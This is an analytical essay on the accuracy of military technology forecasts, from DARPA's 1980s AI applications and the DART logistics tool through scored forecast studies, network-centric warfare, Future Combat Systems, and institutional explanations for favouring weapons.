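The land vehicle's task was the hardest because it required vision. The planners estimated its vision system would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, while the computers of the time managed 30 million to 40 million. Its reasoning would come from an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and need to apply 7,000 a second, on a computer small enough to fit on board.

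The Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation, draws heavily on Roland and Shiman to describe how DARPA set the milestones. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and when. He thought their answers too cautious and added about 20 per cent. They protested, and the two sides compromised. Ronald Ohlander, who ran DARPA's vision research, still considered the project "a real stretch". The Army saw no urgent need for a robot scout and would not commit money to its early development.

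In 1985 the contractor, Martin Marietta, had the vehicle follow a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. By 1987 it could drive several kilometres of road at roughly 15 kilometres an hour and steer round obstacles. It still had trouble with shadows and changes of light, and was far from able to cross a battlefield. DARPA began winding the project down in 1988, but universities continued research on road-following, which contributed to later self-driving vehicles.

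### The Pilot's Associate

The Air Force, unlike the Army, wanted its application and ran much of the work from its own laboratory in Ohio. Early studies divided the job among five expert systems, which covered mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In 1986 DARPA awarded $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft for a version to help attack ground targets and $13.2 million to Lockheed for one to help in air combat. Both companies agreed to cover half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter.

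In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so it was six times too slow to use. Its developers expected this because they had not used the fastest computers available, and they correctly assumed that hardware would improve quickly. After another successful demonstration in November 1989, the Air Force continued working towards a version for real aircraft.

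The project ended in the early 1990s because of problems that faster computers could not solve. The expert systems sometimes gave a pilot conflicting advice because each had its own goal, and Lockheed's engineers had to invent a way to infer the pilot's intentions. The software could not reliably recognise an opponent's manoeuvre or predict where it would lead. Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, who worked on the project for the Air Force, wrote in 1991 that it had "often needed nonexistent technology". They presented this as a success because the programme was supposed to expose such gaps, which it probably did, although Congress had funded it to produce a co-pilot.

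### Battle Management

The Navy's software did useful work within four years. DARPA split Battle Management into three projects, and the most successful was for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. In 1985, developers installed their computers in a room near the operations centre there and fed them the same data the headquarters received. They kept the room isolated so that a fault could not disturb real operations. Officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it.

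By 1987 the system could cut some planning tasks from fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes, according to the Good Science Project. The first of its expert systems began helping to monitor ships in the Pacific. A sister project put a version aboard a ship in 1986. It could not yet run in real time, but the Navy took it on a six-month tour and thought it worth improving. Many of the Carnegie Mellon University researchers on this project had no security clearance, so they worked with invented data and handed over a new version twice a year to find out whether it worked on real data.

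The Navy's project had advantages over the others partly because its officers worked beside the developers. Its task was also easier in that the fleet's data was already in a form a computer could read, while the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate had to interpret a changing physical scene in seconds.

### DART

The AI of this period that people most often credit with helping to win a war was a logistics tool outside the three showcase applications. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, US Transportation Command had to move an army to Saudi Arabia. Its detailed plan for such movements was a large database that listed each unit or load, its origin, its destination and when it had to arrive. Planners changed these entries constantly and then had to check whether the available ships, aircraft and ports could carry out the revised plan.

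The older systems were slow. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, had reason to criticise them because they were describing their own system, but their criticisms were detailed. They reported that creating or changing the database often took longer than the crisis it was meant for, and that running a transport simulation and acting on the result could take days. They blamed the Defense Department's slow purchasing for the lack of tools that businesses and universities already had, such as modern workstations and graphical displays.

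The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) put the whole job on a planner's own workstation:

1. The planner imported the movement database from the military's existing network.
2. The software showed the movements on a map, and the planner could select and edit them in groups.
3. The planner set the number of aircraft and ships and the capacity of the ports.
4. A simulation moved the loads through this network and estimated when each would arrive.
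5. Graphs compared the transport needed with the transport available and showed which ports would be overloaded.
6. The planner changed the plan and ran the simulation again, then sent the finished version back to the network.

The planner could now repeat this loop in minutes. Fikes and Garvey (2020) report in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, their history of DARPA's work on reasoning software, that the time needed to estimate feasibility fell from four days to hours. They also make clear that people wrote the plans and DART checked them. SCOOP's simplified method had divided the work in the same way forty years earlier.

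The developers built the first version in about eight weeks. Transportation Command's statement of how it would use the tool is dated 30 October 1990, and the first user's manual is dated 16 November. Planners at Transportation Command and European Command used the tool that winter. The work went quickly partly because Stephen Cross, an Air Force major at DARPA, had proposed in May, before the invasion, research on crisis planning.

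Fikes and Garvey call DART the first major operational military deployment of AI, overlooking the Navy's software at Pearl Harbor. It is also debatable how much of DART was AI. Berliner and colleagues credit "intelligent systems technologies", but most of the improvements they list are a modern database, a graphical interface and faster hardware. One of DART's simulations was an existing transport model.

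### Did DART repay thirty years of research?

Many histories of AI repeat the claim that DART repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. They usually credit it to Victor Reis, who directed the agency during the Gulf War. In a long interview for DARPA (2007), Reis recalled what the agency had done for that war, including a computer reconstruction of a tank battle and an infrared beacon that helped American forces recognise their own vehicles, but he did not mention DART. He may well have made the claim elsewhere, but DART evidently wasn't the achievement he remembered first.

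The US Commerce Department gave the claim official standing in its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. The assessment says DART "reportedly more than offset" all the agency's AI spending, but gives no source or calculation. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, dropped "reportedly" and widened the claim from one agency to all US government spending on AI. He was introducing a volume of research from the programme that had produced DART, so he was hardly neutral.

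None of these accounts gives a figure for the savings. The Commerce Department put the Defense Department's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994. Earlier budgets were smaller, but thirty years of spending must have totaled many hundreds of millions of dollars. Savings on planners' salaries could not have repaid that, so the rest would have had to come from chartering fewer ships, flying fewer loads or finishing the deployment sooner. Measuring those savings would have required an estimate of what planners would have done with the old tools.

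The timing also limits how much DART could have saved. The deployment began in August, and DART was not ready until November. It could have helped with the second large movement, which brought an armoured corps from Germany, but not with the forces that had already arrived. The savings also came partly from ordinary databases and displays, not only from AI research. DART was clearly useful and may have saved a great deal of money, but the claim that it repaid thirty years of research is unproven.

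### The four questions for computers

The official forecasters of 1945 expected missiles, fast aircraft, better communications and air supply, but said little about computers. The Commerce Department later made a similar mistake when it estimated that the country needed about a hundred mainframes. Neither group expected much of the computer, so neither was choosing between weapons and support uses for it.

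Armed forces bought each early machine for one specific job. The number of purchases was balanced between support and mixed uses, but spending was not, because SAGE alone cost far more than the other three machines together. In the 1960s the Air Force became one of the largest buyers of integrated circuits, which it needed for the guidance computers in its Minuteman missiles.

Codebreaking was the computer's most important use in the Second World War almost by default, because Colossus was the only one of the four projects running in time. Ranking the later uses is harder. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs that American aircraft dropped in the 1991 Gulf War but destroyed a large share of the important targets. Computers also handled payroll, supplies and transport schedules, and an armed force of that size could not easily have gone back to using clerks.

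Forecasters did not expect computers to transform weapons, so the first part of the weapons-bias claim fails for computers if it concerns forecasts. The second part holds only in the sense that forecasters underrated every use of computers. If SAGE and missile guidance count as weapons uses, the armed forces' spending on computers leaned towards weapons, but this was hardly an error, because guidance turned out to matter a great deal. If they count as support, most of the spending went to support. The idea that information would decide wars came later, with the network-centric warfare writers of the 1990s.

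### The four questions for early AI

DARPA officials made the main forecasts in 1983, with a ten-year timetable. A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the choice of applications for Cooper. In December 1984 the panel endorsed all three and suggested others, including logistics management. Roland and Shiman record that the programme had started well before then.

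The budget and the publicity had different priorities. Kahn's draft put four-fifths of the money into general technology, and the final plan kept a large technology base to support the three applications. The services put their own staff and money into the Navy's planning software and the Air Force's co-pilot. Reis said in an interview that General Lee Butler, who headed plans for the Joint Chiefs of Staff around 1990, had told him that the military did not need more "wonderful new weapons" and that DARPA should work on lowering costs.

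The clearest results came in planning and logistics. Besides DART, the Commerce Department's assessment describes a program that balanced the cargo in transport aircraft and cut load planning time from about a week to about an hour. No comparable evidence exists for early AI in combat.

The first part of the claim has weak support here. DARPA overrated both the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate, but the vehicle was a scout, and only the Pilot's Associate could arguably count as a weapon. The second part has more support, because DARPA left logistics out of its showcase applications and the same AI techniques soon proved useful there. But those applications did include planning software for the Navy, which worked. The third part is doubtful, because Cooper chose the applications partly for what Congress and the services would fund, and the Army never asked for the land vehicle.

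## How accurate have formal forecasts been, and did they overrate information?

Famous forecasts make a poor sample. A few researchers have instead scored every item in a set of old technology forecasts. Their results bear on both the weapons-bias claim and the opposite claim, that American defence thinkers of the 1990s expected too much from sensors and networks.

### Eighty-one statements about 2020

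The largest such exercise on military technology is by Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Alexander Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Philip Perconti was its director. They looked for forecasts about warfare in 2020 published in the 1990s, and settled on five sources:

- a 1991 thriller by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer
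- a 1996 magazine article by Richard Newman
- a 1996 report by Michael Vickers for a think tank that works mainly for the Pentagon
- the Army After Next project, which a group of Army officers ran between 1995 and 1997
- a 2000 book by Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution

Only the Army After Next project was an armed force's own forecast, and it supplied 14 of the statements. O'Hanlon supplied 33, the most of any source.

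Kott and Perconti considered only forecasts about ground warfare and left out any too vague to judge, such as the "growing role of information". They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so if a source thought a technology was possible provided research went well, they recorded a prediction that it would be available by 2020. This left 81 statements, including predictions that unmanned aircraft would serve as scouts and that networks would reach individual soldiers.

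Ten senior Army scientists, all civilians with doctorates and at least 20 years' experience, then marked the statements from public information. Each worked alone and could skip subjects outside his or her field, so each statement got between four and ten marks. A statement was entirely true if, by 2020 and in any technologically advanced country, one of these conditions held:

- engineers had built an actual system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations
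- a company was offering the system for sale
- somebody was using the system in operations, even experimentally

Assessors could give part marks, but mostly gave 0 or 1. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing mark and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best. The average over all 81 statements was 0.76. The results by category, with the number of statements counted from the paper's appendix, were:

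| Category | Statements | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired at visible targets ("line of sight") | 9 | 0.50 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |

The first four categories, which Kott and Perconti call physical, averaged 0.65, and the three information categories averaged 0.87. If half marks count as a pass, 30 of the 43 physical statements passed, as did 36 of the 38 information statements. In their significance test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was 0.0044, or 0.035 if a pass needs more than half marks.

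Those probabilities overstate the evidence, because the test treats each statement as an independent trial. Several of the command and control statements are versions of one idea, a shared electronic picture of the battlefield: the network will assemble the picture, the picture will refresh every 20 seconds, and commanders will stay linked to it on the move. If one came true, the others probably did too.

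The lowest score is also partly due to disagreement among the forecasters. One of the nine line-of-sight statements is that a laser on a combat aircraft will be able to destroy another aircraft, and another is that no ground or air platform will have laser weapons. Two others contradict each other in a similar way about electromagnetic guns. About half of those four statements had to be wrong, whatever happened.

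### Readiness, omissions and one parachute

The study's most useful result for the weapons-bias claim may be that nearly half the statements concern information, so these forecasters were not fixated on guns. But the physical and information groups do not match the division between weapons and support uses. The physical group includes unmanned scouts, which are a support use. The information group includes microwave weapons and a network that lets a commander order an attack by clicking on an icon, which is at best only partly a support use.

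Kott and Perconti have no category for logistics. One of the 81 statements is about supply. It predicts that armies will use stealthy parafoils, which are steerable parachutes, for precise resupply, and Kott and Perconti put it under platforms. Three more concern fuel-efficient vehicles, lighter propellant and lighter power sources, which would have reduced the supply burden indirectly. No statement mentions repair, stock control or transport scheduling, although planners had used DART to schedule transport in the Gulf War. The five sources may have discussed supply in passages that Kott and Perconti did not extract, so the count does not show whether the sources or the extraction neglected logistics.

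Readiness is also different from importance. In the average, a parafoil counts as much as the arrival of computers on the battlefield, and a technology that one country had on trial counts as much as one that decided a war. Kott and Perconti chose to score readiness because big wars are rare and nobody can observe the effect of a weapon that has not been used. That makes the scoring more objective, but a defence ministry also needs to know which of the available technologies will matter most. Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, argues that the evidence on that question is still inadequate for land warfare.

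The authors consider their failure to count omissions a more serious limitation. Because such a study scores only what forecasters wrote down, a technology that nobody mentioned cannot lower the score. For example, all eight cyber and electronic warfare statements in the list describe attacks on an enemy's systems, and none predicts that an army's own weapons and supply networks would become vulnerable to the same attacks.

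Kott and Perconti (2025) repeated their conclusion for a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, putting accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. The figure comes from the same scores as before, so it adds no independent support.

### Why other studies got lower marks

Other researchers, marking other sets of forecasts, have found far lower accuracy:

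| Study | Forecasts | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, military, for 2020 | Exists somewhere by 2020 | 81% with half marks or more |
| Albright | 100, all fields, for 2000 | Panel's average verdict at least "okay" | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Happened close to the forecast date | 14% for horizons of 11 years or more |
| Mullins | 435, all fields, 10 years or more | Happened close to the forecast date | 35% |

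The difference in tests explains much of the gap. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which drew on research done for the Pentagon, counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. An event forecast in 1996 for 2020, 24 years ahead, would have had to happen between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, including dates before the forecast. O'Hanlon's statement that "a tank munition will be laser-guided" was true, on its face, of missiles that Soviet tanks could fire through their guns in the 1980s. He probably meant something more advanced, but the statement as marked does not specify that.

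Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when. Kott and Perconti's test is almost entirely about whether something would happen, so it suits experts.

The company that had done the Pentagon work, now called BryceTech, later checked forecasts on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins (2018) reports in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* that 152 of 435 succeeded. Technology forecasts did slightly better than average, at 37 per cent. Those that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 per cent. Most of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. One predicted that soldiers would have a light personal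 rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading the forecast.

Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) tested a list of a hundred innovations that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 when they published it in 1967. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. They judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication accurate, but no more than 50 per cent in any other field, including defence. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) lists cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence among the four worst-rated forecasts, alongside human hibernation. Kahn and Wiener appear to have expected at least 90 per cent of the hundred to come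 true, so they were badly overconfident.

Albright's result resembles Kott and Perconti's, and Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others. Albright's explanation is that computing power was already growing steadily in 1967 and kept growing. But weapons have improved steadily too. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), Kott measured how much kinetic energy a weapon system can direct at a target, per unit of time and per unit of the system's mass. He found that this measure has doubled roughly every 15 years since about the 1830s, across systems ranging from foot soldiers with rifles to tanks.

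The speed of a trend may matter more to a forecast's accuracy than its steadiness. Suppose a forecaster underestimates the performance a task requires by a factor of four, or two doublings. In computing, where performance doubles about every two years, the prediction comes true about four years late. In direct-fire weapons, where doubling takes about 15 years, it comes true about 30 years late. Even a careless forecast about computers therefore has a good chance of coming true within two or three decades.

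Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why the grant-making organisation learned little from studies of past forecasts, even the BryceTech study it had paid for. Old forecasts are often vague, few forecasters stated how confident they were, and there is usually no simple baseline method to show how hard the forecasts were. Many forecasters also had little incentive to be right. For example, Newman's readers would not have checked his article in 2020, and Peters was writing a novel.

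### O'Hanlon marks his own forecasts

O'Hanlon's forecasts do allow a rough baseline, because he sorted every technology on a fixed list into one of three grades. In his 2000 book he judged how fast 29 military technologies would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a couple of tens of per cent, "high" meant something like 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously couldn't attempt. Michael O'Hanlon, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, went back over the list in 2018:

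| Grade he gave in 2000 | Technologies | Still right in 2018 | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 0 | 2 |

He was right about computer hardware and software, the only two technologies he had expected to be revolutionary. The number of transistors on a chip rose from roughly 10 million in 2000 to more than a billion by 2015. He was also right that engines, fuels, explosives, ships and armour would change slowly. But all of his "high" grades were wrong. He underrated robotics, which deserved "revolutionary", and overrated the rest. Radio and laser communications advanced only moderately, and the US Army still widely used a radio family that predated his book. Chemical and biological detectors, radio-frequency weapons, non-lethal weapons and biological weapons also fell short of his forecast.

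A forecaster who predicted "moderate" for all 29 technologies would have matched 24 of O'Hanlon's final grades, while O'Hanlon's own forecasts matched 19. But that forecaster would have missed computers, which mattered more than most of the other technologies combined, so the comparison reflects the weakness of counting matches as much as the quality of O'Hanlon's forecasts.

He was less accurate on information technologies than on others, the opposite of Kott and Perconti's result. He graded 6 of his 11 sensor, computer and communication technologies correctly, and 13 of the other 18, though the difference means little with so few items. He was judging how fast technologies would improve, while Kott and Perconti were judging whether a thing existed. It is easier to predict that there will be better radios than to predict how much better they will be.

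O'Hanlon attributes his mistake on robots to looking at technologies one at a time. Small computers, sensors and airframes combined into drones that were more useful than the separate advances suggested. He also did not foresee the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks, which gave American forces urgent reasons to hunt individuals from the air.

Cyber vulnerability was a worse miss, and O'Hanlon thinks it may be the most consequential development of the period. His list had no row for it, so the marks leave it out. In 2017 the Defense Science Board concluded that the Pentagon could vouch for the cyber defences of virtually none of its major weapons. Supply is also at risk. A retired Army logistician told O'Hanlon that the Army had routinely lost track of its shipments in the 1991 Gulf War and was much better at tracking them by 2003. He feared that an enemy's cyberattacks might undo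 that progress in a future war.

### What advocates promised from networks

O'Hanlon wrote his 2000 book to argue against the many American officers and analysts who believed that a revolution in military affairs was under way, a change in technology and organisation as large as the one that produced tank warfare and aircraft carriers by the Second World War. They often started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and argued that other military technologies were beginning to advance at a similar speed.

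Admiral William Owens, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, expected American forces to be able to see nearly everything of military importance in a square 200 nautical miles on a side, day or night and in any weather. Others thought that sensors would make the oceans transparent. O'Hanlon objected that almost no electromagnetic radiation penetrates more than 100 to 200 metres of water, and that sonar was a mature technology.

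In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka gave the programme its best-known form, network-centric warfare. Their argument had four steps:

1. Connect sensors, commanders and weapons in one network.
2. Units then share what each of them sees, so that all have the same picture.
3. With the same picture, units can coordinate with one another without waiting for detailed orders.
4. The whole force therefore acts faster than the enemy can respond.

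They borrowed a rule from computer networking, that a network's value grows with the square of the number of members. A network of n members has n(n−1)/2 possible links, so 10 members have 45 and 100 members have 4,950. The formula counts every possible link, whether or not it is useful. A company commander under fire has no use for most of those 4,950 links, and each extra message takes some of his attention.

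One of their main examples was the American retailer Wal-Mart, which used data from its tills to restock its shops. The Pentagon's 1996 vision document made "focused logistics" one of its four main concepts, alongside manoeuvre, precise strikes and protection. The weapons-bias claim therefore does not describe these forecasts well, because they gave supply a prominent place and treated information as the source of nearly every other improvement.

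Some of the advocates proposed cutting combat units, overseas bases and peacekeeping to pay for research and new equipment. If they were wrong about information, any resulting shortage would be in troops and armour.

### Iraq after 2003

An early test came in Afghanistan in March 2002, when American forces studied a stretch of the Shah-i-Kot valley, about ten kilometres by ten, before attacking al-Qaida fighters there. The political scientist Stephen Biddle later found that the Americans had located fewer than half the enemy positions before ground troops ran into them.

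The invasion of Iraq a year later went more as the advocates had hoped. A force less than half the size of the 1991 coalition took Baghdad in three weeks. Many vehicles carried Blue Force Tracker, a display that showed friendly units on a digital map, and commanders credited it with keeping units together in darkness and sandstorms. Information about the enemy was much worse. On the night of 2 April, an American battalion holding a bridge over the Euphrates fought off thousands of Iraqi soldiers with tanks, and its commander said he had received almost no warning.

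"Focused logistics" had been a forecast, but the new network equipment went to combat units first and support units last. On 23 March a maintenance company without Blue Force Tracker took a wrong turn into Nasiriyah, where Iraqi fighters ambushed it and eleven American soldiers died. Supplies also remained hard to track. Congress's auditors found a $1.2 billion gap between the goods the Army had recorded as shipped to the theatre and those that units there had recorded as received.

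After the Iraqi army dissolved, American forces fought guerrillas who looked like civilians. Sensors designed to find tanks could not pick them out, and roadside bombs became the largest single cause of American deaths. The Pentagon's organisation for defeating the bombs received more than $18 billion between 2006 and 2011. Its jammers worked well against radio-controlled detonators, but bomb-makers then switched to wires and pressure plates. The Pentagon also spent more than $40 billion on about 27,000 mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. These relied on heavy armour and a hull shaped to deflect the blast, and O'Hanlon notes that hardly any of their technology was new. Kott and Perconti nevertheless list them among his correct forecasts.

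The occupation of Iraq after 2003 is a fair test of whether network-centric warfare was the right priority, though not of whether it works against other armies, which is what the theory was about. It tests the priority because advocates had proposed to fund network-centric warfare by cutting the troops that an occupation needs.

### Lebanon in 2006

Israel's 34-day war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, came closer to what the advocates had in mind. Hezbollah held ground and fired rockets from it. Israeli officers had adopted American ideas about using precise strikes to paralyse an enemy. The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was an air force general who hoped to avoid a large ground campaign.

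On the first night, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Hezbollah's longer-range rocket launchers, which Israeli intelligence had spent years locating. But Israel could not find enough of the small, short-range launchers that crews hid in villages and bunkers. Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets during the war, including more than 200 on the last full day. About 120 Israeli soldiers and more than 40 Israeli civilians died, and more than 1,000 people died in Lebanon.

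When the ground forces went in, they performed poorly. They had spent years policing the Palestinian territories, and the army had cut training for its reserves. Some units ran short of food and water. An official Israeli inquiry, the Winograd Commission, blamed the political and military leadership and the state of the ground forces. It is hard to say how much of this was due to faith in sensors. The reservists would still have lacked training if intelligence had been better, but confidence that aircraft could do the job had made that training seem reasonable to cut.

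### Future Combat Systems

The US Army staked more on information than anyone else. Through Future Combat Systems, which entered full development in 2003, it planned to replace much of its heavy equipment with 18 new systems joined by one network, including eight kinds of manned vehicle, several robots and drones, and unattended sensors and missile launchers. The vehicles were to weigh about 20 tons, against nearly 70 for an Abrams tank, so that a medium transport aircraft could carry them. The Army expected thinner armour to be acceptable because crews would know where the enemy was and fire first.

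The Army's cost estimate rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion a few years later, and the Pentagon's independent cost analysts thought the total would more likely exceed $200 billion. The planned software almost tripled, from about 34 million lines of code to about 95 million. The vehicles exceeded their weight limit. Congress's auditors warned repeatedly that the Army had begun development before most of the key technologies were mature.

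In April 2009 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the manned vehicles, which were expected to cost more than $87 billion. He said the design did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, where crews needed armour because they often did not know where the enemy was. By then the Army had spent about $18 billion on the programme, and within two years it had abandoned most of the programme's other parts.

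Kott, writing a decade later, called the programme "visionary but ill-fated" and argued that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology was decades away. O'Hanlon had made such a forecast in a 2000 book, which found little in the trends for engines and armour to support light, fast vehicles that could survive on a battlefield. Kott and Perconti's list includes his statement that tanks will be no lighter than in the 1990s. The Army After Next project instead forecast a craft made from light materials with much more firepower, mobility and speed. The Army had both forecasts available and spent its money on the second. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* points out that programme managers competing for funds have reason to prefer the hopeful forecast.

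Whether Future Combat Systems supports the weapons-bias claim depends on how it is classified. It combined weapons and information, and its vehicles accounted for more than half of the estimated cost. The Army overrated weapons again if it counts as a weapons programme, by assuming that a network could replace armour, but overrated information if it counts as an information programme. The vehicles fell in the physical categories, where Kott and Perconti found forecasts least reliable, and the network could not make up for their light armour.

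### The defenders' reply

Defenders of network-centric warfare reasonably argue that these examples don't test the theory. They say Future Combat Systems failed because the Army managed the acquisition badly, trying to develop too many things at once and requiring them to fit in the hold of one type of aircraft, so its failure doesn't show that networks lack value. They add that Israel in 2006 had sensors and aircraft but no ground force ready to act on what they found, and that the theory always required both.

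They can also point out that networks proved valuable against insurgents once organisations changed around them. In Iraq, General Stanley McChrystal's special operations command put intelligence analysts and raiding teams on one network and let them act without waiting for approval from above. Its raids rose from fewer than 20 a month in 2004 to about 300 a month in 2006. This fits the pattern expected of a general-purpose technology, whose gains follow complementary innovation. But the number of raids measures only activity, and historians still dispute how much the raids contributed to the fall in violence from 2007, when the United States had also sent more troops and many Sunni tribes had changed sides.

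The advocates may have been early rather than wrong, as the bomber enthusiasts of the 1920s were. By 2024 both sides in Ukraine were using small drones to watch the front line so closely that vehicles near it could seldom move unseen. This was close to what Owens had promised, though over a much narrower strip. Cebrowski and Garstka had expected such knowledge to produce quick victories, but because both sides had it, both dispersed and dug in, and the front moved slowly.

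## Why might forecasts or budgets lean towards weapons?

Air forces between the wars overrated the bomber, but most officers before 1914 judged electricity and the lorry soberly. Any explanation for a lean towards weapons has to account for both cases. Scholars have proposed several causes, some of which would distort what people expect from a technology, while others would distort only what an armed force buys.

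### Weapons are easy to picture

Beckley remarks that writers on military innovation dwell on the projectile. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, suggests a psychological explanation in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, part of a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*. People absorb pictures quickly but need effort to work through an analysis, so an official who buys equipment will take in an animated film of a new missile more readily than a paper on its advantages and drawbacks. Officials short of time also tend to judge by one attribute that is easy to defend, such as a missile's speed, and neglect others, such as how hard it is to maintain.

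Lin relies on general research about judgement and cites no experiments on how officials respond to such films. His main examples of excessive optimism are missile defence, hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and the rail gun, which fires projectiles with magnetic fields. The US Navy spent about $500 million on the rail gun over fifteen years before cancelling it in 2021. Because these are all weapons, they are not evidence that people are more optimistic about weapons than about radios. Lin's one contrasting example is a support use, the satellite navigation system GPS, which Congress's auditors criticised in 1977 because its intended users had not formally established that they needed it. This contrast fits the claim that forecasts lean towards weapons, but Lin chose the examples on both sides.

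### Service identity

Armed services have strong ideas about what they are for. In his 1989 book *The Masks of War*, Carl Builder described a US Air Force devoted to flying machines, a Navy devoted to independent command at sea and an Army rooted in its people. In *Investing in Emerging Technologies* (2023), the political scientist Schneider traced American unmanned systems from torpedoes to drones and concluded that these identities usually mattered more than technical progress. The services tended to put crewed platforms first, munitions and support equipment second, and unmanned platforms last. The Air Force almost cut GPS several times because it questioned whether satellites should take priority over bombs that pilots guided by laser. In its Future Combat Systems program, the Army concentrated on the vehicles and underfunded the network linking them.

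This ranking puts munitions level with communications, so it shows a preference for crewed platforms more than for weapons. After the First World War the US Navy neglected torpedoes in favour of aircraft, submarines and carriers. In the 1970s the Air Force resisted cruise missiles because it feared they would weaken the case for its B-1 bomber. It also put up considerable resistance to arming the Predator, a reconnaissance drone, before September 2001. A budget built around crewed platforms would still look weighted towards weapons, because bombers and tanks count as weapons uses. A planner who responded by cutting spending on all weapons might cut the missiles that the service had already neglected.

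Schneider and Julia Macdonald extended the argument in their 2025 book on unmanned systems, *The Hand Behind Unmanned*. They argue that buying drones for Iraq and Afghanistan displaced cruise missiles, resilient communications and early warning, which again include both weapons and support. Wes Hutto, reviewing the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, objected that they do not settle whether beliefs or the wars themselves were responsible. Another reviewer, writing in Studies in Intelligence in 2026, noted that the book hardly discusses the CIA, which helped to pioneer the Predator and has no pilots' tradition to defend.

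### Posen, Rosen and the drone pilots

The political scientists Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen disagree about whether armed forces can overcome such preferences by themselves. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a RAND study for the US Army, describes both positions. In Posen's view, armed forces, like other organisations, protect their budgets, manpower and territory, and they rarely make major changes unless civilian leaders force them to. Rosen thinks officers can make such changes themselves, because their profession is to keep the state secure. For this to happen, senior officers with a new idea of how to fight must create a career path on which younger officers who share the idea can win promotion.

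Posen and Rosen both studied British air defence in the 1930s. Posen credited civilian ministers with pushing an air force focused on bombers towards fighters and radar, while Rosen stressed the work officers had already done on air defence. Isaacson and colleagues tested the theories on Israel's army from 1948 to 1982, North Vietnam's from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War of 1932–35 between Bolivia and Paraguay. They found that senior champions and open career paths helped. But they chose three successful innovations, so they could not tell whether failed reforms had champions too.

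Both theories explain why an organisation keeps doing what it already does. They predict a lean towards weapons only where the officers who operate weapons also control promotion.

The US Air Force's drone pilots are a partial test of the career argument. Until 2010 the Air Force had no career field for them and assigned pilots from crewed aircraft to fly drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a study by Colonel Bradley Hoagland, who found that drone pilots' rate of promotion to major had been 13 per cent lower than other pilots' over five years. He attributed this to their inability to meet education and training requirements. Congress also demanded an explanation for what it called "persistently lower" promotion rates.

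The promotion gap then narrowed. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that drone pilots had been promoted at broadly similar rates to other pilots since 2013. Air Force officials credited the career field they had created for drone pilots in 2010. Stars and Stripes' *Promotion rates improving for Air Force drone pilots, GAO says* gives the 2017 rates for promotion to lieutenant colonel as 75 per cent for drone pilots, 83 for fighter pilots, 78 for bomber pilots and 72 for pilots of transport and similar aircraft.

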